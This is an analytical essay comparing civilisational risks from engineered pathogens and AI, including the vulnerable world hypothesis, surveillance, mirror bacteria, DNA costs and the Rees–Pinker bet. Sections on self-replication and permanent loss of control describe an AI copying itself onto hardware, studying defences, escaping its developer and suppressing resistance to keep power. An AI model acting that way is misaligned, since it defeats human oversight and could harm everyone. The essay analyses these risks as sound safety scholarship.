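The risk rises from negligible to more likely than not, although nobody in the example has become more malicious or more skilled. But the formula gives the chance of devastation only if one successful attack is enough to cause it, as in bio-doom. If attackers had to destroy a hundred cities separately but succeeded only once on average, civilisation would almost certainly survive.

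The physician John Sotos developed a similar model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). In it, *E* is the number of people or groups able to end civilisation, and *P* is the chance per year that each of them does so, on purpose or by accident. Civilisation then has an even chance of ending within about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years.

To roughly estimate *E*, Sotos searched the medical database PubMed for work on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.5 million author names, of which 180,000 appeared on five or more publications. He thinks a few innovations could quickly raise *E* to 10,000. With *E* at that level and *P* at 1 in 10 million, civilisation would have a 1% chance of ending within ten years and an even chance of ending within about 700 years. However, writing papers on genetics does not show that someone could make a weapon and deliver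 it worldwide, and Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people engineer organisms. He also has no data for *P*, so these probabilities depend on a guess about human behaviour that the model does little to support.

The illustration above has the same weakness. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. He offers no count, though he notes that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought biological and nuclear weapons. His figure is also a share of the population, whereas *q* is a yearly rate. If a million people with access included one willing person who made one attempt in ten years, the chance of success would be about 10% instead of 63%. People with access are also not a random sample of the population. Long training and background checks may keep some dangerous people out, but someone who wants to cause a catastrophe may train for that purpose.

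The chance of success probably also changes as access spreads, because the first thousand people might be experts while most of the next million might not be. If the average chance of success fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, the risk with a million people would return to 0.1%. So wider access is dangerous only if the technology also gives newcomers a realistic chance of success.

Attempts may not be independent either. One attack could inspire others, as Bostrom expects, or frighten governments into preventing the next one. Sotos's model omits the effect of near misses, though he says better defences would reduce *E*.

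Sotos also claims that civilisation's prospects are worse than his formula implies if *P* varies around an average. This is correct when the rate differs from person to person, although the effect is tiny if all the individual rates are small. The opposite is true when everyone shares one rate and its value is uncertain. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no small group could make such a pathogen, and a 10% chance that the expected number of successes among the million people is ten. The average is still one expected success, but the chance of at least one is now 10% rather than 63%. This matters a great deal for engineered pandemics, because the main doubt is whether small groups could cause one at all.

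Uncertainty also explains Bostrom's pessimism about changing people's motives. With a million people in the illustration, halving *q* would cut the risk from 63% to 39%. But Bostrom expects halving the apocalyptic residual to reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because he doesn't know, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with some future technology. Halving a number lowers it by 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 10% of a range of three orders and 5% of a range of six. He sees more value in screening people while a technology is new and only specialists in certain laboratories can use it.

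### Surveillance and world government

Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an approach he calls differential technological development. He opposes stopping technology altogether because he thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. In biology, for example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that individuals would not need their own synthesis machines. Governments could license amateur biologists, and funders could put more money into monitoring outbreaks. These proposals are close to the view that most technology should develop freely, with a few exceptions.

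Bostrom considers such measures only partial protection. A general defence against Type-1 vulnerabilities would require police to intercept nearly everyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. As an extreme case, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. If this cost $140 per person per year, he says, the total would be less than 1% of world GDP. Strong global governance would also be necessary, because a pandemic could begin in a single country that refused to monitor its citizens.

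Other objections may be more serious than the financial cost. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots and silence unpopular opinions, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never allow an alternative. Even a well-run system would accuse many innocent people. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, a system that wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 will flag about 1,000 innocent people for every dangerous one. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of several cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. To meet that ratio, the system could wrongly flag at most one innocent person in 10,000.

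Bostrom doubts there would be time to build such a system after a clear threat appeared, because a laboratory could publish a result and a blogger could explain its destructive use a few days later. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

Surveillance might also increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards kill her father and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A fictional example isn't evidence of how common the effect is, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat *q* as fixed.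 Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that people could find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Such a map could also help anyone looking for a weapon, and Bostrom warns that assessing risks can create dangerous information.

The Panopticon could make the risk from AI worse. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that AI safety researchers all agree it would be disastrous to give an AI most of humanity's sensory data and the power to summon armed officers. A reader replied that the essay had no evidence of such agreement, and that many researchers might accept this arrangement if the AI were properly aligned. But if alignment is unsolved, a government might protect itself from pathogens by giving enormous power to a system it couldn't control.

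Readers of the essay also complained that its author treated Bostrom's analysis as a recommendation. Bostrom does say that the hypothesis gives people a reason to favour more surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves open whether the dangers of those measures outweigh that reason.

### Is the world vulnerable?

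Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, poison, germs or computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who compared weapons on an index of lethality. Sandberg found that the most powerful weapons had become far more lethal, but that an AK-47 and a nuclear bomb were about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons required large support teams. One reader objected that people who steal a weapon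 do not pay what it cost to build.

Hanson's point undermines the claim that individuals are steadily becoming more dangerous. It is weaker against Bostrom's hypothesis, because a black ball could arrive without a prior trend. Past experience with explosives, for example, was a poor guide to fission. Nielsen (2023) recalls in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off.

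Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Unlikely but extreme scenarios can be used to argue for less government as well as more, since a world government could itself become a catastrophe, and it is hard to weigh these scenarios against each other. He adds that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing the response to fears about nanotechnology.

Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously but doubts that anyone can test it in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the idea that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under the semi-anarchic default condition. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume this without argument. One possible argument for it is that if destruction were easy, it would already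 have happened by chance. Nielsen answers that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, and that someone who understands the science can search for a dangerous one.

Nielsen adds that how dangerous a technology is depends on its surroundings. Fire does less harm where there are fire-resistant buildings and fire brigades, and whether a microbe causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immunity. He is reluctant to accept Bostrom's remedy and suspects there are alternatives. But he also asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats while preserving liberty, though he has no design for it.

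*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that good vaccines or protective equipment could make mass surveillance unnecessary even if a pathogen capable of killing billions existed. A reader replied that a Type-1 vulnerability already assumes such protection would fail. The reader is right about Bostrom's definition, but a definition cannot show that any real pathogen would defeat the protection people could build.

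## Does the harm spread by itself, and can it be undone?

Because the pathogen in Bostrom's bio-doom scenario replicates itself, it is much worse than a bomb that is equally hard to build. How much worse depends on how easily the pathogen spreads.

### How an infection grows

Epidemiologists describe the growth of an outbreak with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people one infected person infects. A single case leads to about Rⁿ new cases in the *n*th round of infection, or generation. At R = 3, the tenth generation has about 59,000 cases (3¹⁰). If generations are five days apart, reaching the tenth takes about seven weeks.

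At R = 0.9, each generation is on average smaller than the last. The expected total, counting the first case, is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The outbreak therefore ends by itself after about ten cases. Someone who infected 1,000 people at the start would cause about 10,000 cases in all, so when R is below 1 the harm grows only in proportion to the effort, as it does with bombs. If R is above 1, the size of the first release soon matters very little.

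Growth at R = 3 can't last, though, because the 21st generation would have more than 10 billion new cases, which exceeds the number of people alive. As people die or become immune, those who are still infectious meet fewer people they can infect. In the simplest textbook model, where everyone mixes at random and nobody changes their behaviour, an infection with an R of 3 eventually reaches about 94% of the population. The other 6% would be nearly 500 million people today. A higher R would leave fewer people uninfected, but real populations don't mix at random, which would leave more. Self-replication explains how a small release could become a global catastrophe, but explaining extinction requires further assumptions.

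Many biological weapons don't spread in this way. Anthrax bacteria multiply inside a patient, but the patient almost never infects anyone else, so R is close to zero. When a Soviet military laboratory accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979, they drifted over a town and killed about 60 people, but the outbreak went no further. In 1977, an influenza strain appeared that was nearly identical to one from 1950, which 80,000 Hours considers consistent with a faulty vaccine trial. That strain was far less deadly per infection than anthrax, but it spread around the world, and its descendants circulated for three decades. An exception based on self-replication would therefore cover only pathogens that spread readily and would leave out much of the engineering of microbes.

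### In what sense AI replicates

Anyone with the file containing an AI model's weights can copy it at almost no cost, and each copy is as capable as the original. But the file does nothing until a computer runs it, and the largest models need many expensive chips. A virus reproduces using its host's cells, whereas an AI system would have to rent, buy or steal hardware, and the hardware's owner could switch it off.

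People already make huge numbers of copies of AI models, as companies run them for customers and hobbyists download them. This isn't self-replication, because the copying stops when people lose interest. A self-replicating AI would have to obtain computing power and start new copies without help. It would then have something like an R of its own, the average number of further working copies that each copy set up before someone shut it down. The copies would die out if that number were below 1, but if it were above 1 they would multiply until they ran short of accessible hardware.

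Computer worms have spread like this for decades, but a worm is a small program that can run on any vulnerable machine. Fewer machines could run an advanced AI. However, a worm can use only the methods its author gave it, and a biological virus changes through random mutation. A capable AI could study the defences against it and look for a way round them. Its copies could also share what they learned, so missing one copy might be worse than missing one infected patient.

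The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, has tested some of the skills an AI would need to copy itself. It said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that success rates in simplified, controlled settings had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but it judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

A model can be good at the individual steps of replication and still usually fail to complete them all. Suppose there were five steps and a model had a 60% chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all five would be 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If it could try each step three times, its chance per step would rise to 94% and its chance of finishing to 72%. These numbers are only illustrative. A failed attempt might alert a computer's owner, and one step might be much harder than the tests suggest. But a moderate improvement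 in reliability could turn a system that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. Developers have released considerably more capable models since the institute made its judgement, so that judgement is weak evidence about what AI can do now.

Self-replication also matters more for pandemics than for AI. A pathogen that doesn't spread can't cause a pandemic, but an AI could cause a catastrophe from a single company's data centre. If it did need millions of copies, the company might already be running them. Self-replication would still make an AI harder to stop.

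### Inventions and releases

A technology's invention, its release and the damage it does can each be irreversible, and one may be irreversible when the others are not.

Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to train a language model or synthesise DNA, but the same is true of almost every published invention. Even a disease that has disappeared can remain a danger, because scientists have published the genetic sequences of several pathogens. 80,000 Hours notes that they have already recreated the 1918 influenza strain. Chemists also still know how to make chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, but governments phased them out and the ozone layer has begun to heal. Permanent knowledge is a serious problem only if governments can't control the materials, equipment or people needed to use it, so permanence alone does little to distinguish AI and pathogens from other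 risks.

A contagious release is sometimes reversible if people act early. Wiblin and colleagues mention that the SARS virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004, and that foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a British research facility in 2007 and again soon after repairs. Chinese officials traced and isolated the people exposed to SARS, British officials ordered the slaughter of infected herds, and both outbreaks ended. Once a disease has spread worldwide, it is far harder to eliminate. Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated, and the final campaign took ten years even though doctors had a good vaccine and the virus had no animal host.

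With AI, the answer depends on how the developer distributes the model. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours. It can't withdraw open weights, which anyone can download and keep. If the developer later finds a dangerous ability or a flaw, people who have the weights can ignore the warning, and they can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. In this respect, publishing weights is harder to undo than a laboratory leak, because health officials can at least look for people with symptoms, and there is no similar sign that someone has a copy of the weights.

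A downloaded model has limits that a pathogen lacks. It doesn't install itself on the computers of people who don't want it, and it gains no new abilities unless somebody works on it. Newer models will also overtake it, so its users may face defenders with better tools. An AI that copied itself to avoid being shut down would be much more like an epidemic, because people would have to find every working copy to stop it.

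### Recovery after past pandemics

The irreversible damage that matters most here is damage from which humanity's prospects never recover. Past pandemics give some reason to expect recovery. The Black Death is most commonly thought to have killed about a third of Europe's people, though credible estimates range from 25% to 60%. Europe's population took more than a century to return to its earlier level, but its states, trade and universities survived. The 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people, or 2.5% to 5% of humanity, but had relatively little effect on the course of history.

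Some older disasters may have been smaller than their reputation suggests. 80,000 Hours lists the sixth-century Plague of Justinian among the worst pandemics on record, but it also cites Mordechai and colleagues (2019), who found little evidence of a collapse when they examined papyri, inscriptions and ancient pollen. Disease rarely wipes out other species either. Smith, Sax and Lafferty (2006) examined 833 plant and animal extinctions since 1500 and found that infectious disease had contributed to fewer than 4% of them, though they warned that the records were incomplete.

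The worst losses followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas. Mexico lost about 80% of its native population during the sixteenth century, and European diseases probably played a major part. Some other peoples may have lost as many as 98%. Their descendants are still alive, so even losses on this scale need not end in extinction. But the Aztec state never returned, and the survivors lived for centuries under foreign rule. War and forced labour, as well as disease, contributed to that outcome. A population can therefore survive but lose control of its future, which is closer to what Ord fears from AI than from a pathogen. We can learn little from this example about how survivors would manage if there were no conqueror.

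None of these pandemics killed a large share of people everywhere at once. Before 1492, oceans separated the peoples of Eurasia and the Americas, so a plague on one side left the other unharmed. The 1918 virus reached most of the globe but killed a small share of its people. If a pandemic killed half the population of every country, no untouched region could send food or doctors. But about four billion people would survive, and they would have the farmland, libraries and machines of a population twice as large.

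To cause extinction, the pathogen would also have to reach people in isolated places. In 1918, American Samoa kept influenza out with a strict quarantine and had no deaths from it. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship land and lost about a fifth of its people. If Fodor is right that roughly 7,000 survivors could be enough, a few successful quarantines might save the species. Isolation works even when nobody understands the disease, but it would be difficult to keep up for years because many islands import their fuel and much of their food.

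80,000 Hours replies that an engineered pathogen need not resemble a natural one. Some biosecurity experts worry about a "stealth" pathogen that would spread without symptoms and cause severe harm years later. Someone with HIV can be infectious for a decade or more before feeling ill. A disease that combined such a delay with easy transmission could reach remote places before anyone knew to impose a quarantine. But HIV spreads only by a few routes, and Fodor's doubts about combining extreme properties apply here too. The reply gives a good reason not to treat past pandemics as an upper limit, but it doesn't show that anyone could make something much worse.

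### Permanent loss of control

No comparable record exists for AI, because humanity has never lost control of its future to a machine. The reasons for thinking such a loss would be permanent are therefore theoretical. A pandemic eventually runs out of people to infect, and the survivors can start to rebuild. But an AI system that had taken control to pursue a goal would have a reason to keep that control. It could place copies of itself in many countries, watch for resistance and act against it early.

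Human dictatorships have ended partly because dictators die, and because they depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse orders. An AI might have neither weakness. A terrible pandemic might leave very few survivors, but nothing would be working to prevent their recovery.

This argument assumes that the AI could manage without human cooperation. At present, people run the power stations, make the chips and repair the data centres. If they could still cut the power, a takeover might last only days before they regained control. A takeover would be much harder to reverse if robots could do this work, or if hospitals and food supplies depended so heavily on the AI that switching it off would kill millions. So the point at which people could no longer regain control depends on how much of the economy they have automated as well as on how intelligent the AI is.

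### The warning about mirror bacteria

Biologists have described a hypothetical organism, the mirror bacterium, for which past pandemics would be an especially poor guide. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth almost always builds proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and the World Health Organization explains in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that evolution could not produce one from existing life because it could not reverse all the molecules at once.

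In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, argued in *Science* that nobody should try to create a mirror organism (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Several of them had seen creating one as a long-term goal but changed their minds after analysing the risks, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They worried mainly that immune systems, which recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, might fail to detect or clear a mirror bacterium, and that the viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not control it either. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water like an invasive species.

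Two members of the group write in Think Global Health that bacteria living in the environment could become a continuous source of infection. R would then be a poor measure of the danger, because people would keep catching the disease from their surroundings even if no patient ever infected another. An island's quarantine would fail once the bacteria were in its soil. Most antibiotics would not work, because they too depend on the handedness of their targets. Researchers might develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but WHO thinks protecting every affected species would probably be impossible.

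The scientists think research on individual mirror molecules should continue, but not research towards a mirror organism that could replicate itself. The molecules could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and they can't multiply if they escape. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting in January 2025, draws the same line between separate components and anything capable of self-replication. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief from March 2026, also draws it, and rates the risks of the molecules as low and those of a self-replicating organism as extraordinarily high.

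The warning quickly changed what researchers said they would do. Nearly 100 scientists, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025. The article in Think Global Health said that, to the best of its two writers' knowledge, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. That may not be entirely right, because *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reports that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell. The restraint is also voluntary, so it doesn't bind anyone who disagrees with it, and the October 2026 article in The Straits Times was still calling for global rules.

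Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable warnings of trouble from mirror life, and they think the first successful experiment might also be the moment containment became impossible. They therefore reject the usual approach of waiting for early signs of trouble and adjusting the rules. They want the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is trying. Their argument applies the case against trial and error to a technology that doesn't exist yet. People can still prevent its invention, which they can no longer do with language models and genetic engineering.

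Other scientists doubt that the danger is so great. Participants at a September 2025 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), disagreed about the threat and noted a lack of evidence for assessing it. They did not know how quickly an immune system would respond, whether mirror bacteria could survive outdoors or whether predators would eat them. *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, a preprint from May 2026, used population models to study what would happen after an escape. In the models, mirror organisms struggled to find usable nutrients and lost out to established life. The preprint concluded that widespread establishment was "highly unlikely".

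How reassuring this is depends on what normally limits bacteria. If the main limit is food, a microbe that can use only some of it should do badly. But if bacteria are limited mainly by viruses and predators, a microbe that escaped them might thrive even on a poor diet. Even a low chance of the microbe establishing itself would not be very comforting if there were repeated releases, or if a population established in one favourable place could spread.

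Experts also disagree about how soon mirror organisms could be made. WHO reports an estimate of at least a decade, with large investments and major technical advances. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China who works on mirror molecules, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026) that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Meanwhile, scientists can test how immune cells react to individual mirror molecules, which would reduce the uncertainty without creating anything that could reproduce.

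Waiting would also sacrifice little. WHO sees few likely benefits from mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity, since chemists could make enough of the useful molecules by other means. It is harder to argue for similar restraint on AI, because a pause would delay valuable products and research, and there is no boundary as clear as self-replication between AI models that are safe to build and those that are not.

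## How cheap has access become?

Restraint like that proposed for mirror bacteria is easiest while almost no one is able to break it. Genetic engineering and AI already have huge numbers of users, and people who group the two as risks argue that access is still getting easier. But access depends on equipment and skill as well as money, so a chart of falling prices can make a technology look easier to use than it is.

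### Reading and writing DNA

DNA is a string of chemical units called bases. Sequencing reads the order of the bases in a sample, and synthesis makes new DNA with its bases in any order a customer chooses. Both have become much cheaper, but the cost of sequencing has fallen much further.

NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, has tracked sequencing costs since 2001 at the centres it funds. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the figures, puts the cost of reading a human genome at about $500 in 2022, after a 190,000-fold fall in two decades, which implies a cost of about $95 million in 2001. If the cost had halved every two years, matching the doubling of computing power under Moore's law, it would have fallen only about a thousandfold. It fell fastest in 2008, from about $3 million in January to $750,000 in October, when the centres adopted machines that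 read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once. NHGRI counts labour, chemicals and machines but leaves out most of the analysis that follows. Since 2008 it has also assumed that an existing human genome is available for comparison, so an unfamiliar genome of the same size would cost more.

No public body keeps a similar record for writing DNA. Rob Carlson (2022) began surveying the industry in 2000, largely by telephone. By his figures, the price of a synthetic gene fell 200-fold between 2003 and 2017, halving about every 22 months. BioBricks' *Gene synthesis price, from the vendors' own pages* (2026) lists the prices four suppliers advertised in August 2026.

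| Year | Price per base | Price of a gene 1,000 bases long |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $4 | $4,000 |
| 2009 | $0.39 | $390 |
| 2014 | $0.15 | $150 |
| 2017 | $0.02 | $20 |
| 2026 | $0.07 to $0.15 | $70 to $150 |

All four suppliers charge more than Carlson's price for 2017. His figure may reflect cheaper deals than suppliers advertise, or prices may have risen since. The Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two* gives an even higher range of €0.10 to €0.30. Carlson warned that prices could rise, because suppliers had often sold DNA at a loss and many had gone bankrupt. If his 2014 figure is comparable with the 2026 median advertised price of $0.11, the price of writing DNA has fallen by only about a quarter in twelve years. At $0.11, a string of DNA as long as the human genome would cost about $330 million, if anyone sold one, whereas reading a human genome costs a few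 hundred dollars.

Synthetic genes could become cheaper still. Suppliers used to build most genes from short DNA strands made in fairly large volumes, and the price of those strands fell only from $0.08 per base in 2009 to $0.05 in 2017. Suppliers can now make the strands in tiny volumes on a chip-like surface called an array. Carlson's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025) gives a claimed price of $0.00001 to $0.001 per base for array strands, but he found reliable data hard to get. A finished gene costs more than its strands because someone must still join them and check the result for errors.

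According to these figures, a person on a modest budget can now afford to sequence a whole human genome, which was out of reach ten years ago, when it cost more than $1,000. Ordering a gene was already affordable then.

### Skill as the real barrier

Cheap DNA matters less than it seems, because it is only one of the things a biologist needs. If DNA makes up 5% of a project's cost, getting it free saves 5%. Carlson adds that synthesis is no longer needed once a design is finished, since living cells can copy DNA in any quantity. Low prices mainly help people who are still trying many designs.

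A bigger obstacle may be tacit knowledge, practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to pass on in writing. A newcomer can follow a method that lists every ingredient and temperature and still fail, because they can't tell which small departures matter or why nothing grew. Experienced biologists also struggle to repeat one another's work, and they often solve the problem by visiting the other laboratory. In *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) likens this to the difference between repairing a washing machine with a manual and repairing it with a tutor who helps with each problem as it arises. He thinks AI can be that tutor at the laboratory bench, and researchers have begun to test this in trials.

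If skill is the main barrier, publishing a gene's sequence or halving the price of DNA does little to help an amateur. The history of state programmes gives this view some support. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons over several decades, which suggests that the work was hard even with trained staff and government funding. But the size of the Soviet programme overstates what someone would need to start a pandemic, because military planners wanted large stockpiles and reliable weapons, and starting a pandemic would require neither.

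Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that wanted to kill nearly everyone, is a closer comparison. It had a lot of money, its own laboratories and members with science degrees. In the early 1990s it tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but nobody is known to have died. It then turned to a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

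The cult's failure is good evidence that malice and money aren't enough, but weaker evidence that similar groups will keep failing. Aum chose its scientists from among its believers, worked in secret and had an impatient leader, so a better-run group might have done better with the same equipment. It also failed more than thirty years ago. And neither botulinum toxin nor anthrax spreads easily from person to person, so even a successful attack would have shown only that the cult could poison a city, not that it could cause a pandemic.

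In *Our Final Hour* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees noted that Aum had tried and failed to obtain a sample of the Ebola virus, and he claimed that by 2003 the cult could have made the virus itself with help from the internet. That claim depends on a group being able to follow written instructions, which people who stress tacit knowledge doubt.

### How skill spreads

Tacit knowledge does not always stay scarce, because engineers can build a skill into a machine and companies can sell its results to people who never learn it. Both have happened with sequencing. In his 2025 update, Carlson describes the UG 100, an instrument that can read more than 30,000 human genomes a year and needs about an hour of human work to start a run. Few biologists now make their own genes, because they can order them.

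Services have limits, though. A supplier sells standard products, such as a gene of a given length, but the customer must still decide what to order, combine it with everything else and work out what went wrong. The customer also depends on a company that can refuse the order. This dependence has been strong in DNA synthesis. According to Carlson, nobody sold new commercial synthesis machines in the decade after 2011, so the expertise stayed with a few suppliers while more people used it. This is closer to the arrangement Bostrom recommends, in which a few monitored companies make DNA, than to the popular idea of people having synthesisers at home.

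Some dangerous people already have the skill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes the common observation that people who want to commit mass murder rarely have deep biological expertise. But the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory who had spent much of his career on anthrax. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove his guilt. If the FBI was right, neither the need for tacit knowledge nor cost prevented the attack. A trained insider gains little from cheaper DNA, so falling costs would mostly add to the danger from people outside laboratories.

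Specialists have made clear progress. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had built the extinct horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, which implied that someone could also rebuild smallpox, its close relative. The team's members were expert virologists, so their result doesn't show how soon non-specialists could do the same.

### A bet on a million casualties

According to *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, The Independent's review of the British edition of his book, Rees publicly bet $1,000 in 2002 that an accidental or deliberate release of engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020. He expected to win the bet, though he hoped he wouldn't.

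The terms of the bet changed slightly. The book, as quoted in *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*, requires a million deaths. The version on Long Bets, a website for wagers about the future, instead requires a million "casualties" from one event within a six-month period starting no later than December 31, 2020. Under the definitions quoted in Bob Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other*, casualties should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, and "bioerror" means an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack.

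Rees predicted on Long Bets that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, and that governments would enforce rules against it no better than they enforce drug laws. He later contrasted nuclear weapons, which need large, conspicuous and specialised equipment, with biology, which uses small-scale equipment that also has many innocent purposes.

The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side of the bet in 2017, for $400. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), which the two men wrote together, sets out both positions. Pinker thought that people took pessimists more seriously than optimists, whatever the evidence, and that the odds are against any extreme and specific event that has never happened before. He also made a version of the argument from skill, that few people want senseless destruction and only a fraction of them have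 the knowledge, intelligence and discipline to engineer a pathogen. He added that complex plots tend to fail through mishaps, incompetence or betrayal. Rees replied that even one success would be too many if the damage spread around the world.

Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties before the deadline. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depended on whether the virus had come from a laboratory. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured a natural origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. But he and Rees agreed to wait for better evidence.

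In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a test. The science writer Matt Ridley, who believes that Covid came from a laboratory, reports that Rees would win if at least two of 11 public health agencies had said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Ridley correctly expected the agencies to say nothing. The two men had adopted a question from the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), which resolved as "No", so Pinker won by their own criterion.

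Pinker won his bet with Rees, but the result is weak evidence about how the pandemic began. In *Betting men*, a letter to the Spectator, Pinker (2024) accepted that winning would not settle the scientific question. He had told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak, which would have made Rees's forecast correct, at 60%. Rees also thought the odds had tilted towards a leak.

A proven leak would mean that an accident among professional scientists had killed millions. That would be strong evidence of danger from laboratories, but it would not support everything Rees predicted, because it would not show that thousands of amateurs had gained the same power. The absence of a successful attack doesn't show that they hadn't. If such an attack had a 3% chance of happening each year, the chance of 18 years without one would be 0.97¹⁸, or about 58%. The bet could be evidence that the risk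 was not very high, but it couldn't distinguish a small risk from a negligible one.

### Using AI and building AI

The price of using AI has fallen faster than the price of writing DNA ever did. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that is usually shorter than a word. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 compared the prices of models that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. The lowest price fell by a factor of about 280, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

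This is the price of a fixed capability. The newest models cost much more than the cheapest adequate ones, and models that reason at length may use many more tokens per task, so a customer's bill can rise even as the price per token falls. But someone who only needs what the best model could do two years ago can usually get it for very little money.

Open-weight models widen access further. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that these models trailed the best models by months. If that gap persists, abilities that companies now offer only with safeguards will soon be available without them. Tabarrok also asks what will happen with models that no large company controls.

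AI also differs from biology in that it spreads more easily to people without specialist skill. Training a leading model takes a great deal of tacit knowledge, which a few hundred engineers have gained from earlier attempts. The finished weights contain the results of their work, so someone who downloads the model doesn't have to learn how to train one. But someone with a published gene sequence still needs laboratory skill to use it.

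Building a model at the frontier has become more expensive over the same period. Sam Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI had spent more than $100 million training GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had more than doubled each year since 2016. These costs can rise while use gets cheaper because developers spend their savings on making better models. Suppose that better methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability to a third each year, and that a leading developer also triples its budget. Its next model would get nine times as much effective investment. The old level of ability would become cheap, while building the best models would become too expensive for almost everyone.

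The cost that matters for misuse is the cost of using a model. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only a model that is good enough and won't refuse. As prices fall and open-weight models improve, more people can get such help, which increases the number of people with access, a factor in Bostrom's argument. They would still have access to existing models even if the cost of training the next frontier model doubled.

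Loss of control could begin without any of these users. A developer runs a new model on its own computers before selling access to it, and may use it for research before releasing it. If the model were capable of escaping control, it could do so then. Only one company would need to be rich enough to build it, and the risk from this first system would not depend on the price of access, the number of users, or whether anyone else could afford to build another.

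The high cost of building frontier AI makes its developers easier to find. A training run needs enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, so it resembles Rees's description of nuclear weapons more than his description of biotechnology. A government could regulate a handful of companies without watching every user, but it would still have to regulate them well, since a single failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

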